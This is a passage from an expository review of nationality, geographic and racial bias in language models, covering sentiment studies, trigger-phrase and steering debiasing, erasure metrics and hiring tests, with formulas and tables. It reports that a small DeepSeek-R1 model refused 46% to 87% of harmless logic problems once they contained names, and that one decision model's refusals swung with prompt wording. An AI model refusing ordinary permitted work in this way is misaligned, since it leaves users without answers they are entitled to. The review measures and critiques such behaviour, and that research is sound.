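Common adjectives in the stories about France were "good", "important" and "best". For Tunisia they included "violent" and "terrorist", and for South Sudan "illegal", "dead" and "poor". GPT-2's stories scored on average 0.83 below the news articles for the five lowest-scoring countries, but only 0.11 below for the five highest-scoring. GPT-2 therefore did more than repeat the tone of the press, although articles from a country's own newspapers are not a neutral standard.

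Venkit and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 portrays countries badly when few of their people write on the internet. They sorted countries into four groups by number of internet users and into another four by national income. Average sentiment fell from 0.495 in the group with the most users to 0.176 in the group with the fewest, and from 0.254 in the richest group to 0.089 in the poorest. The control stories averaged about 0.30, so mentioning a nationality lowered sentiment in every income group.

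They report correlations with sentiment of 0.818 for internet users and 0.935 for economic status, which look stronger than they are. Correlating the averages of the four income groups with their rank gives 0.936, and doing the same for the internet groups, with countries that lack data placed last, gives 0.819. The published figures therefore seem to be based on four income-group averages and five internet-group averages, not 193 countries. With so few points, neither correlation would be significant at the usual 5% level. Direct comparisons between groups are better evidence. Every other internet group scored significantly below the top one, but only the poorest income group scored significantly below the richest.

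The claim that a country's number of internet users explains how favourably it is described has other weaknesses. Venkit and colleagues counted total users, which depends heavily on population, yet Finland, Ireland and San Marino, which all have small populations, were among the five most favourably described countries. The reported averages are also hard to reconcile with the table, because one group averages 0.495 although no country scores above 0.375. Poverty and news of war would explain the lowest scores at least as well as the number of internet users.

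### How trigger phrases work

To debias the stories, Venkit and colleagues used a trigger, a phrase placed before the prompt to change what the model writes next. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, had developed a way to search for such phrases automatically. The search needs a collection of prompts about different groups, such as "The woman was described as", and possible endings labelled negative, neutral or positive. For a trigger $t$, a group $d$ and a label $r$, it adds up how likely the model finds the endings:

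$$F(r;t,d)=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid t,\,x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt about the group and $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of an ending with that label. To reduce bias between two groups, the search looks for the trigger that makes neutral and positive endings more likely for both and negative endings less likely for both:

$$\max_t\ \sum_{d\in\{d_1,d_2\}}\big[F(\text{neutral};t,d)+F(\text{positive};t,d)-F(\text{negative};t,d)\big]$$

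The search begins with the phrase "the the the the the the". It goes through the tokens one at a time, uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements, and keeps those that improve the total. It stops when no replacement helps. The formula doesn't require the resulting trigger to make sense. One trigger for the dialogue model DialoGPT read "MITkjRole Advent agile pace". Without the trigger, the model suggested that Shanice was known for fighting people and called Molly a great writer and comedian. With it, the model described Shanice as a professor at MIT and Molly as a former administrator at a consulting firm.

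In tests on GPT-2, these triggers narrowed the gaps in negative text about Black and White people, women and men, and gay and straight people. Sheng and colleagues did not test nationality. Venkit and colleagues did, using two ordinary adjectives, "hopeful" and "hardworking", rather than searching for triggers. Earlier research had found these adjectives effective against anti-Muslim text. They placed them before the nationality, as in "hopeful French people".

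### Brighter stories and fairer ones

The adjectives brought the groups closer together. The table gives average sentiment before and after.

| Group | Internet users, before | Internet users, after | Income, before | Income, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.495 | 0.351 | 0.254 | 0.449 |
| Upper middle | 0.256 | 0.326 | 0.178 | 0.358 |
| Lower middle | 0.241 | 0.422 | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Low | 0.176 | 0.400 | 0.089 | 0.376 |
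| No data | 0.206 | 0.421 | – | – |

The top group no longer differed significantly from the others. The gap between the highest and lowest groups fell from 0.319 to 0.096 for internet users and from 0.165 to 0.091 for income. Much larger gaps remained between individual countries. France's lead over South Sudan fell from 1.10 to 0.50, and it remained that large because the stories about France also became more positive.

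Making every story more cheerful does not in itself remove bias. If a phrase added the same amount to every country's score, the gaps between countries would stay the same. Gaps can also shrink simply because the scale ends at 1, which leaves stories that are already positive less room to rise. A strong enough phrase would push every country's score towards 1 and make the scores nearly equal, whatever the stories said.

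Venkit and colleagues compared the original stories with stories beginning "The people are", but they report none beginning "The hopeful people are". Without this second control, their results can't show how much mentioning a nationality still lowers the sentiment once the adjective is there. The adjective also changes who the stories are about, so a story about hardworking Tunisians doesn't show what the model writes about Tunisians in general.

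Later tests confirm that reducing negative text and reducing differences between groups are separate results. In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) applied triggers found by search to the largest GPT-2 and measured both. Their bias score is the percentage of groups that may receive hostile text at a higher rate than the overall rate. On ToxiGen, one of two test sets in the table that include nationality, the trigger made toxic text more common but lowered the bias score.

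| Test set | Hostile text, before | Hostile text, after | Bias score, before | Bias score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 11.9% | 17.2% | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| HolisticBiasR | 18.5% | 20.1% | 66.8% | 61.1% |
| Regard | 25.1% | 18.2% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

By this definition, the trigger reduced bias on all three, but on two of them the model wrote more hostile text than before. The bias score is also coarse, since the ToxiGen result corresponds to a change from ten of 14 groups to eight.

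### ChatGPT is kinder but still ranks countries

By 2023, chatbot training had done much of what triggers were meant to do. For *Quite Good, but Not Enough*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2024) had GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, write 4,680 texts in Chinese and English about the people of 195 countries. They also rescored the GPT-2 stories of Venkit and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 1, hate speech scores averaged 0.112 in GPT-2's stories and between 0.003 and 0.040 in ChatGPT's English texts, depending on the prompt and the randomness setting.

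Scores this low make it hard to see differences between countries, so Zhu and colleagues had linguists compare texts instead. They removed the country names from 780 Chinese texts and showed the texts to the linguists in groups of four. The linguists picked the friendliest and the most offensive text in each group, and the researchers used a statistical model to turn 11,700 such comparisons into a score for each text. Texts about countries with higher income per head, higher human development and happier populations scored as friendlier. The total number of internet users, which was stressed in the earlier experiment, had no consistent link to the scores.

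The 780 texts answered a question about what stereotypes people hold, so the ranking may partly reflect common stereotypes that ChatGPT was describing rather than a bias of its own. The ranking is still a useful warning about sentiment scores, because texts that are all scored as positive can differ in ways that readers notice. ChatGPT also compared its Chinese texts with one another and its English texts with one another, and the two resulting rankings of countries were almost unrelated. For instance, the Chinese texts were more favorable to the United States than the English ones.

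### The language of the question

Ahn and Oh's finding that bias depends on language also holds for chatbots asked for advice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate universities, places to move to and travel destinations out of 10. Each model rated the same choices in English, Japanese, Chinese, French, German and Korean. In the title's example, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 points in English and 10 in Chinese.

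Local bias here is the average score a country's options received in its own language, minus their average across all six languages. For GPT-4 this was 0.52 points for China and 0.33 for South Korea, but 0.01 for the United States and −0.03 for the United Kingdom. GPT-3.5 had favoured the United States by 0.27 points in English, so bias had fallen most for English speakers. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably reduce the bias. It raised GPT-3.5's bias towards China from 0.19 to 0.68 and left GPT-4's about the same.

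Newer results suggest that the effect varies with the task. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models for bias about countries, politicians and companies, and found that the prompt's language changed the size of the bias but not its direction. Models trained to follow instructions were less biased than their base versions (0.346 against 0.432), and larger models were more biased than smaller ones.

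In *Poli-Bias* (2026), seven models also changed their answers to questions about international conflicts when the user mentioned a nationality. Between 12% and 33% of the answers shifted towards the user's country, and 7% to 23% shifted away from it. The net shift was significant in only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, so flattery of the user's country is at most a small part of the effect.

### Names instead of nationalities

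In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) replaced each nationality in BBQ's nationality questions with a typical first name, so that "Indian family" became "Santhosh's family". The table gives BBQ's bias score for questions whose correct answer is "unknown".

| Model | Nationality stated | Name only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.5% |
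| Claude Haiku | 29.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.7% | 2.7% |

When the story contained the answer, no model's bias score exceeded 3%. Using names reduced the bias in every case but did not remove it. Many names are common in several countries, so a name is a weaker signal of nationality. The lower scores therefore do not show that the models would treat a person fairly once they recognised where the person came from.

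The larger model from each company had the lower bias score, mainly because it made fewer mistakes. When GPT-4o wrongly picked a person, its answer matched the stereotype about 84% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o-mini. This may help explain why studies disagree about whether larger models are more or less biased.

Names can also affect tasks that have nothing to do with nationality. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compared logic problems about people from seven nationality groups with the same problems using "X" and "Y". For 23 of 29 models, accuracy changed by at most 4.7 percentage points. The clear exception was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 13 to 34 points lower with names. Most of the drop came from refusals, which ranged from 46% of problems with Indian names to 87% with Japanese names. Its accuracy on the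 problems it answered varied by only about six points. A test that counts only hostile text would not detect these unequal refusal rates.

### Bias towards states

Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for people of different nationalities, but it is harder to defend for their governments. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, distinguish two kinds of bias, in which a model's picture of the world differs from either the real world or an ideal one. For states, they use the real world as the standard and compare models with United Nations Security Council records.

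In one of five tests, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, a Mistral model and Qwen3 voted on 66 failed resolutions as each permanent member of the UN Security Council. Each vote scored between −1 and +1, with positive scores for votes more supportive than the member's real vote and negative scores for less supportive ones. All four models were too supportive when voting as the United States, the United Kingdom and France, with totals between 13 and 25. GPT-4o-mini was far too hostile when voting as China and Russia, with a total of −30 for each, but the other three models were slightly too supportive when voting as China.

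In another test, Choi and colleagues told the models that a veto had defeated a resolution that had in fact passed, and asked who had probably cast the veto. Three of the four models named Russia most often. Choi and colleagues count this as bias because no permanent member had voted against these resolutions. That conclusion is doubtful by their own realistic standard. Their ranking of the five members from voting records puts Russia last on five of eight Council functions, so Russia may be a sensible guess.

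### Switching off stereotypes inside a model

Recent methods intervene inside the model. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) first make a model more prejudiced to find the parts responsible for the prejudice. For a stereotype such as always being late, they generate 500 short texts about an invented "Country X" whose people fit it. They then add one new token to the model's vocabulary and train only that token's vectors on these texts. The trained token works as a country name that reliably brings out the stereotype.

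They then ask the model pairs of questions that differ only in whether they mention the invented country or a real one. Attention heads are the units within each layer that pass information between tokens. For each head $h$, the method measures how much more it favours the biased answer $y_b$ than the unbiased answer $y_u$:

$$\Delta_h=\mathrm{logit}_h(y_b)-\mathrm{logit}_h(y_u)$$

A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. One version of BiasGym sets the output of the heads with the highest $\Delta_h$ to zero. The other uses steering, which changes activations while the model runs. At one layer, it adds the average difference between the activations for unbiased texts and those for biased texts.

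Islam and colleagues tested both versions on five open models, using prompts about real countries. Another language model rated the stereotyping in each answer from 0 to 3, and its ratings matched people's clear judgements 88% of the time.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Prompt with explanation | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
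| BiasGym, heads off | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| BiasGym, steering | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Both versions of BiasGym also used the prompt in the second row, which asks the model to avoid stereotypes, so they should be compared with that row. For the largest Llama model, the prompt alone achieved most of the improvement. Switching off random heads without the prompt also helped a little, lowering that model's score from 1.49 to 1.22, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than removing a stereotype.

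The results are more impressive on stereotypes that the method had not trained on. In 66 sentences covering 45 new stereotypes, steering reduced the average score from 0.35–0.51 to 0.01–0.05, while the prompt alone lowered it to 0.09–0.24. An older steering method did about as well as BiasGym here, so the invented country may not be essential.

Steering did not change accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but switching off 30 heads lowered it by up to five percentage points. Islam and colleagues suggest that stereotypes and factual knowledge are separate inside the models, but an average over all of MMLU is weak evidence for that. A better test would ask the debiased models factual questions about the same countries. The rating scale also measures only how stereotyped each answer is, so a model could score close to zero and still treat nationalities differently, for example by writing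 more warmly about France than about South Sudan.

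## Location: countries that models leave out or rate lower

Tests of nationality bias examine what a model writes about a named people, but a model can also treat places unequally by rarely mentioning some of them. After the words "I live in", GPT-2 makes "Canada" nine times as likely as "Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) call this geographical erasure in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*. They measured it in ten models and reduced it in GPT-2 by further training.

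### Measuring erasure

Schwöbel and colleagues studied 127 countries for which Wikipedia lists the number of English speakers. For each country, they computed the probability that a model would complete "I live in" with its name, summing over alternative names such as "UK" and "United Kingdom". They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and compared them with each country's share of the English speakers. They used English speakers rather than whole populations because the models had learned from English text.

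A country belongs to the erasure set if its real share is more than $r$ times the model's probability:

$$S_r=\Big\{\,i:\ \frac{p_i^{\text{true}}}{p_i}>r\,\Big\}$$

The size of this set shows how many countries a model underpredicts. The erasure score also takes into account by how much:

$$\mathrm{ER}^r=\sum_{i\in S_r}p_i^{\text{true}}\,\log\frac{p_i^{\text{true}}}{p_i}$$

The logarithm depends on the ratio of the two shares, so a small country counts if the model badly underpredicts it. Multiplying by the real share gives more weight to countries with many speakers.

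Suppose Canada and Pakistan were the only two countries, with 20% and 80% of the speakers, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Pakistan's ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and Canada's is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 3, only Pakistan is in the erasure set, and the score is 0.8 × ln 8, or about 1.66.

Adding up the same expression over all countries gives the KL divergence between the real shares and the model's probabilities. In the example, Canada contributes 0.2 × ln 0.22, about −0.30, which lowers the total to 1.36. Every overpredicted country makes a negative contribution. With a threshold of 1, the erasure score includes all the underpredicted countries and none of the overpredicted ones, so it exceeds the KL divergence. As the threshold rises, fewer countries qualify and the score falls towards zero.

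Schwöbel and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 because it was the whole number at which the two measures came closest for all ten models. The choice is mathematically convenient but isn't based on when underprediction becomes harmful. They mention an alternative threshold of 1.25, based on a US hiring guideline that treats a selection rate of 80% as substantially different.

A single prompt could give an unusual result, so they had ChatGPT reword "I am from" and kept 16 versions. They then varied the subject ("She lives in", "My aunt lives in") to make 955 prompts. Erasure appeared with every wording.

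### The same countries in every model

Of the 127 countries, 22 were in the erasure set of at least one model, and Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda were in all ten. The models ranged from 117 million to 20 billion weights, but size made little difference.

Models split some of these country names into several tokens ("U", "g", "anda"), which distorted Ahn and Oh's bias scores for BERT. The problem is smaller for GPT-type models because they predict each token from the ones before it, so multiplying the token probabilities gives the model's actual probability for the whole name. Schwöbel and colleagues note that names with several tokens still tend to receive lower probabilities.

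The main cause is probably the training text. Schwöbel and colleagues counted how often each country appears in the Pile, the collection of text used to train GPT-NeoX. The Pile and GPT-NeoX both had an erasure score of 0.46 when measured against the English-speaking population. GPT-NeoX scored only 0.08 when measured against the Pile, so it had largely reproduced how often its training text mentions each country. Schwöbel and colleagues describe the correlation as high but give no coefficient, and they did not retrain a model on different text to prove the cause.

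The population figures are also rough. They are often self-reported, include second-language speakers of very different ability, and are missing for much of central Africa.

Low probabilities matter more when a model writes text, because many programs pick each word only from the most likely candidates, and an unlikely country may never appear. Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, had models write over 100,000 sentences per language and linked the people, places and organisations in them to countries. About 11.5% were linked to the United States, although the texts mentioned 246 countries and territories. The ten most frequent countries also took up a larger share of the generated text than of recent news articles.

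*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar gaps in travel advice. It asked a model 280 times which city a person should visit, given an interest such as art, museums or spirituality. Eight sub-regions never appeared in the answers, and another eight appeared at most 10% of the time. These 16 included every sub-region of Africa and four of Asia's five.

There is no obvious standard for how often a model should recommend each city to travelers, since nobody expects recommendations to match world population. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines erasure as playing something down relative to a better alternative, which researchers must specify. For the "I live in" test, the alternative is output that matches the English-speaking population, though people can dispute that choice.

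### Training GPT-2 to name the missing countries

The erasure score changes smoothly with a model's weights almost everywhere, so a model can be trained directly to lower it. Schwöbel and colleagues did this with the smallest GPT-2, using about three quarters of the 955 prompts for training and the rest for testing. They changed only the network's "bias terms", which are constants added at each step of the calculation and are unrelated to social bias.

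They compared this with training on the full KL divergence, which corrects every country instead of only the worst cases. They also compared it with adjusting the temperature, a single number that controls how even all of a model's probabilities are.

| Remedy | Score on training prompts | Score on held-out prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.572 | 0.607 | 24.67 |
| Training on the erasure score | 0.005 | 0.007 | 25.87 |
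| Training on the full KL divergence | 0.021 | 0.057 | 29.52 |
| Best temperature | 0.564 | – | 24.54 |

Training on the erasure score removed about 99% of the erasure and made the model about 5% worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Correcting all countries made it almost 20% worse. The scores in that row are KL divergences, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Changing the temperature achieved almost nothing, because it cannot move probability to a particular country.

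The result is impressive but narrow, because all 955 prompts ask for someone's home country and the training target is the same list of probabilities each time. The model did well on new pronouns, but erasure fell less when the test prompts used new verbs, such as "reside" in place of "live". The effect may therefore not extend to stories, news or travel advice, which Schwöbel and colleagues did not test. Training a model to write "I live in Nigeria" more often also doesn't teach it anything new about Nigeria.

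### Lower ratings for poorer places

A model can mention a place often and still describe it unfairly. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked five models to rate 2,000 populated locations around the world from 0.0 to 9.9. Each prompt gave the location's coordinates, address and a list of nearby places.

The models' ratings were often good on topics with known answers. For average temperature, their Spearman correlation with the real figures was as high as 0.89, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But the models also made systematic mistakes, such as ranking the population density of places in Africa and India too low.

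Five other topics concerned the residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. On these, the models tended to agree with each other, giving low ratings to places in Africa and parts of the Middle East and South Asia and high ones to places in North America, Europe and Australia. An unbiased model would give every place the same rating, rate places at random or refuse to answer. On topics that should not depend on place, such as body temperature, the models showed little agreement.

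Manvi and colleagues measured this bias by combining three quantities:

$$B=\rho(x,y)\cdot \mathrm{MAD}(x)\cdot a^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation between the ratings $x$ and the infant survival rate $y$, which stands in for living conditions. MAD is the mean absolute deviation, or how far the ratings lie from their average, and $a$ is the share of questions the model answers. With a correlation of 0.6, an average deviation of 0.5 points and no refusals, the score is 0.30. If the model refused half the questions, the score would drop to 0.075.

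| Model | Correlation, intelligence | Bias score, intelligence | Bias score, average of five topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

GPT-4 Turbo appeared almost unbiased when rating intelligence because it gave nearly every place the same rating. When Manvi and colleagues replaced its most likely rating with an average weighted by the probability of each possible first digit, the correlation with infant survival rose from 0.22 to 0.59. The model was therefore still biased towards richer places, but by amounts too small to show in its answers. Such small differences do no harm in a conversation, but they could matter in a program that ranks places by a model's probabilities, because a ranking ignores the size of the gaps.

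Later models seem to favour particular regions less when the choice is explicit. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on 100 neutral forced-choice prompts and scored how readily each favoured a region. Scores ranged from 9.5 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 named a particular region even when told that the options were equivalent.

### Decision models still rate poorer places lower

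Companies now also offer decision models, which give a probability for each possible label instead of writing text. They are cheap and fast, so people use them to classify, grade and sort. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) repeated the rating test on six of them in November 2026, with the same 2,000 locations and five topics. It also tested the two general language models on which the four open decision models are based.

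The table shows bias scores for prompts that included coordinates, an address and nearby places. A positive score means that a model rated poorer places lower, following the sign convention of Manvi and colleagues.

| Model | Attractiveness | Intelligence | Likability | Morality | Work ethic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Jev-1.14 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
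| pplx-decider-v1.2 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| GLiDE-27B | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| KnowLine-31B-Gen1 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Sieve-31B-v3 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (general model) | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-4-31B (general model) | −0.01 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

Every decision model rated poorer places lower on every topic, even when the prompt gave only coordinates or only an address. Most of the bias was already in the general models. Turning Gemma into a decision model seems to have added some bias, since the two models built on it (KnowLine and Sieve) scored 0.33 on attractiveness, where Gemma had almost no bias.

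Three of the decision models had higher bias scores for intelligence ratings than Gemini Pro, the worst of the 2024 models. This does not prove that the bias has grown, because Wongso and colleagues averaged over all 100 possible ratings, while the published scores for the older models use only the most likely rating, which can hide small differences.

GPT-6 Luna's low scores have the same weakness as GPT-4 Turbo's. It rated almost every place about 5.0 for intelligence, but the tiny deviations still correlated with infant mortality (−0.62 in a check on 500 addresses). It also refused 8.8% of the intelligence questions. Wongso and colleagues reworded the prompts to see whether its developers had trained it for this particular test. They found no sign of this, since the ratings stayed close together, but refusals depended heavily on the wording. The refusal rate for prompts with coordinates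 rose from 10% to 61% when 0.0 stood for the highest intelligence instead of the lowest.

The benchmark also covers errors in classifying images. The four open decision models were more accurate on everyday photos than an older specialised classifier, at about 63% to 64% against 50%. But their errors were three to five times as concentrated in particular regions, after correcting for clustering that would arise by chance.

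Wongso and colleagues did not try to reduce the bias in the ratings.

### What changes when a model is told where the user lives

Many chatbots receive the user's location along with the question so they can answer requests about shops or weather. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan tested in June 2026 how the location affects answers to questions that have nothing to do with place. In one case, Qwen3 8B received a profile that placed the user in Kiribati and a request for a metaphor about time, and it compared time to a tide in Kiribati.

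Col and Chan paired 100 general requests with each of 193 countries. They put the location in a short profile before the request, in the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the chatbot), or in both. They counted an answer as location leakage if it contained the country's name or one of the longer words in that name.

| Model | System prompt | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
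| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |

Without a location, the rate was at most 0.04% for every model. Unlike the ratings of residents, leakage did not follow wealth, and it had no significant correlation with income per head or internet use. It was most common for countries in Oceania and usually least common for those in Asia. Countries where more people go on to higher education tended to have slightly less leakage (a correlation of −0.20).

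Leakage is a concern because people in different countries get different answers to the same question without knowing why. It is not in itself prejudice, and someone in Kiribati may enjoy the metaphor. Matching country names misses subtler changes, such as a stereotyped character or a different level of detail.

Col and Chan also set the location to "Unknown". Llama's leakage rate was then between 0.48% and 2.86%, or 12 to 72 times the rate without a profile. They conclude that the profile's format alone affects the answers, and some examples support this, including a story set "in the kingdom of Unknown". The multiples are less reliable, because Col and Chan counted answers containing the ordinary English word "Unknown" and compared them with a baseline that counted country names. A fair baseline would count how often "Unknown" appears when there is no profile.

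One attempt to stop leakage used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices while the original weights stay fixed. The training data paired the same neutral answer with every country to teach the models to ignore the location. Llama's leakage rate went from 13.74% to 13.56% and Qwen3's from 12.80% to 12.88%, but neither change was statistically significant.

Col and Chan take this as evidence that geographic bias is set during the original training and that light retraining cannot remove it. One failed training recipe is weak evidence for such a general claim. The models also hardly ever mentioned the countries unless the prompt named them, so the prompt is the more obvious thing to change. Chatbot developers could leave out the location when a request does not need it, or instruct the model to use it only where relevant. Col and Chan gave the models no such instruction.

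### Few studies have tested remedies

*GeoBS* (2025) proposes general measures of geographic bias and notes that few researchers have tried to quantify or reduce it. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test a remedy, and *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* leaves that to future work.

In *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) removed the country names from 100 charts. They then asked six models that read both images and text to summarise each chart as if it described one of 60 countries. Given the same chart of slowly falling unemployment, Gemini 1.5 Flash praised Australia's government but called the fluctuations in South Sudan "alarming".

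Two other models rated how positive each summary was, and Mahbub and colleagues compared every pair of countries. The share of pairs with a significant difference ranged from 14.6% for Qwen2-VL to 44.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Without bias, about 5% would be significant by chance. They also tried adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the country was working very hard to improve the sector in question. This reduced the number of significant differences in four of the six models, by 20.34% for GPT-4o-mini, but many remained. Mahbub and colleagues took the idea partly from the adjectives that Venkit and colleagues had used with GPT-2.

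Other methods retrain the model. Wongso and colleagues mention Urban-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to reduce geographic bias in models that read images. Col and Chan cite a 2025 study by Piot and colleagues in which fine-tuning reduced geographic bias in classification. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes fine-tuning on the demographic profiles that a model represents worst. It then checks the effects country by country, in case improving the answers for one population worsens them for another. The same check would suit any remedy for location bias, since giving one country more probability leaves less for the others.

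### Why deleting location is rarely an option

The projection methods used against racial bias delete the directions that reveal a group. Finding such directions for location would be easy. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, built on earlier work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had recovered the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama 2. Godey and colleagues gave models the question "Where is X in the world?" for 39,504 places. They took the activation $h$ at the last token of the place name and fitted a linear formula to predict its position:

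$$(\text{latitude},\ \text{longitude})\approx Wh+c$$

They fitted $W$ and $c$ on 80% of the places and tested them on the other 20%. Even very small models held enough information for a rough world map, and larger models gave better maps. The formula has two outputs, so it uses at most two directions in the activation. A method such as LEACE could therefore remove the information the formula relies on with little change to the rest of the activation.

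The models also represent relations between countries internally. Faisal and Anastasopoulos identified the units in each model that responded most to news about a given country, then linked countries whose units overlapped. In the multilingual model BLOOM, this produced recognisable clusters for Latin America, Africa and Europe.

The trouble is that many correct answers need this information. A model without it could not reliably say which of two cities is further north, or what to pack for a trip. Wongso and colleagues measured how much a location can help with identifying species in photos. Their method multiplies a decision model's probability for each species, based on the image $I$, by the probability of finding that species at the location $l$, which comes from a separate program:

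$$p(y\mid I,l)\propto f(y\mid I)\cdot g(y\mid l)$$

If a photo fits two kinds of salamander equally well, but one is nine times as common in the area, the combined probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. On one of the two species datasets, adding this location information raised the accuracy of the open decision models by 25 to 27 percentage points and made their errors much less concentrated in particular regions. The separate program was trained on the same dataset, which probably helped. The method brought no gain on everyday photos.

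Deleting location from a model's activations is also the wrong remedy for these biases. Countries that a model leaves out need more representation, which deletion would not provide. A model should also be able to report that infant mortality is higher in one place than another without rating the people there as less intelligent. Both judgements may draw on the same information about the place. If so, deleting coordinates would damage the factual answer, and the model could still infer living conditions from the country's name.

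More training text about neglected places would address the cause more directly, but a larger model trained on the same text may not. In experiments by Godey and colleagues, larger models made smaller errors on every continent, but the errors became more unequal between countries. They measured inequality in relative terms, so if the errors for two countries fall from 10 and 20 to 2 and 8, inequality rises because the second country's error goes from twice the first's to four times. The models also located places more accurately in countries that the training text mentioned more often, though the correlation was mild.

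Deleting location makes more sense when a program has one narrow task that does not depend on it. A hate speech detector, for example, should not judge a message by its writer's country. Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) developed a projection method for such classifiers in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, and country is one of the attributes it covers. The method first removes the directions that reveal an attribute across several languages, then those specific to each language. A single projection for all the languages may miss some of what one language reveals about the attribute.

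## Racial bias in hiring and admissions decisions

When a model screens applicants, its answers affect who gets a job interview or a university place, so a bias can directly cause allocational harm. Two studies tested ways to reduce racial bias in such decisions by changing a model's activations. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) used two small models and invented applicants. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used larger models and real résumés. Both reduced bias in some settings, but only Karvonen and Marks found a method that kept working when the prompt changed.

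### A test with invented applicants

Nguyen and Tan wrote short profiles of applicants to 20 American universities and for 40 jobs. A university profile gave the applicant's grades, number of campus clubs and number of strong recommendation letters. A job profile gave years of experience, highest degree and number of referrals from employees. The only sign of race was a name, such as Connor, Lakesha, Diego or Mei, from lists of 100 names for each of four groups. Two models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, had to answer yes or no to each applicant.

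To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan compared a model's decisions on the same qualifications under names from different groups. Their BiasScore is the standard deviation σ of these decisions, averaged over $N$ profiles and multiplied by 100:

$$\text{BiasScore}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(\{D(q_i,r): r\in\text{races}\}\big)$$

$D(q_i,r)$ is 1 if the model accepts an applicant of race $r$ with qualifications $q_i$, and 0 if it rejects them. For each profile, σ is 0 if all four races get the same answer, about 0.43 if one race gets a different answer from the other three, and 0.5 if the races split two against two. The score therefore runs from 0 to 50. For example, if eight of ten profiles get the same answer for every race, one splits two against two and one splits three against one, the score is 100 × (0.5 + 0.43) / 10, or about 9.3.

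| Model and task | Asian | Black | Latino | White | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% | 13.54 |
| Gemma, hiring | 63.75% | 62.00% | 62.25% | 69.50% | 8.55 |
| Llama, admissions | 56.00% | 51.25% | 51.50% | 50.50% | 14.20 |
| Llama, hiring | 83.00% | 65.75% | 78.75% | 50.00% | 26.79 |

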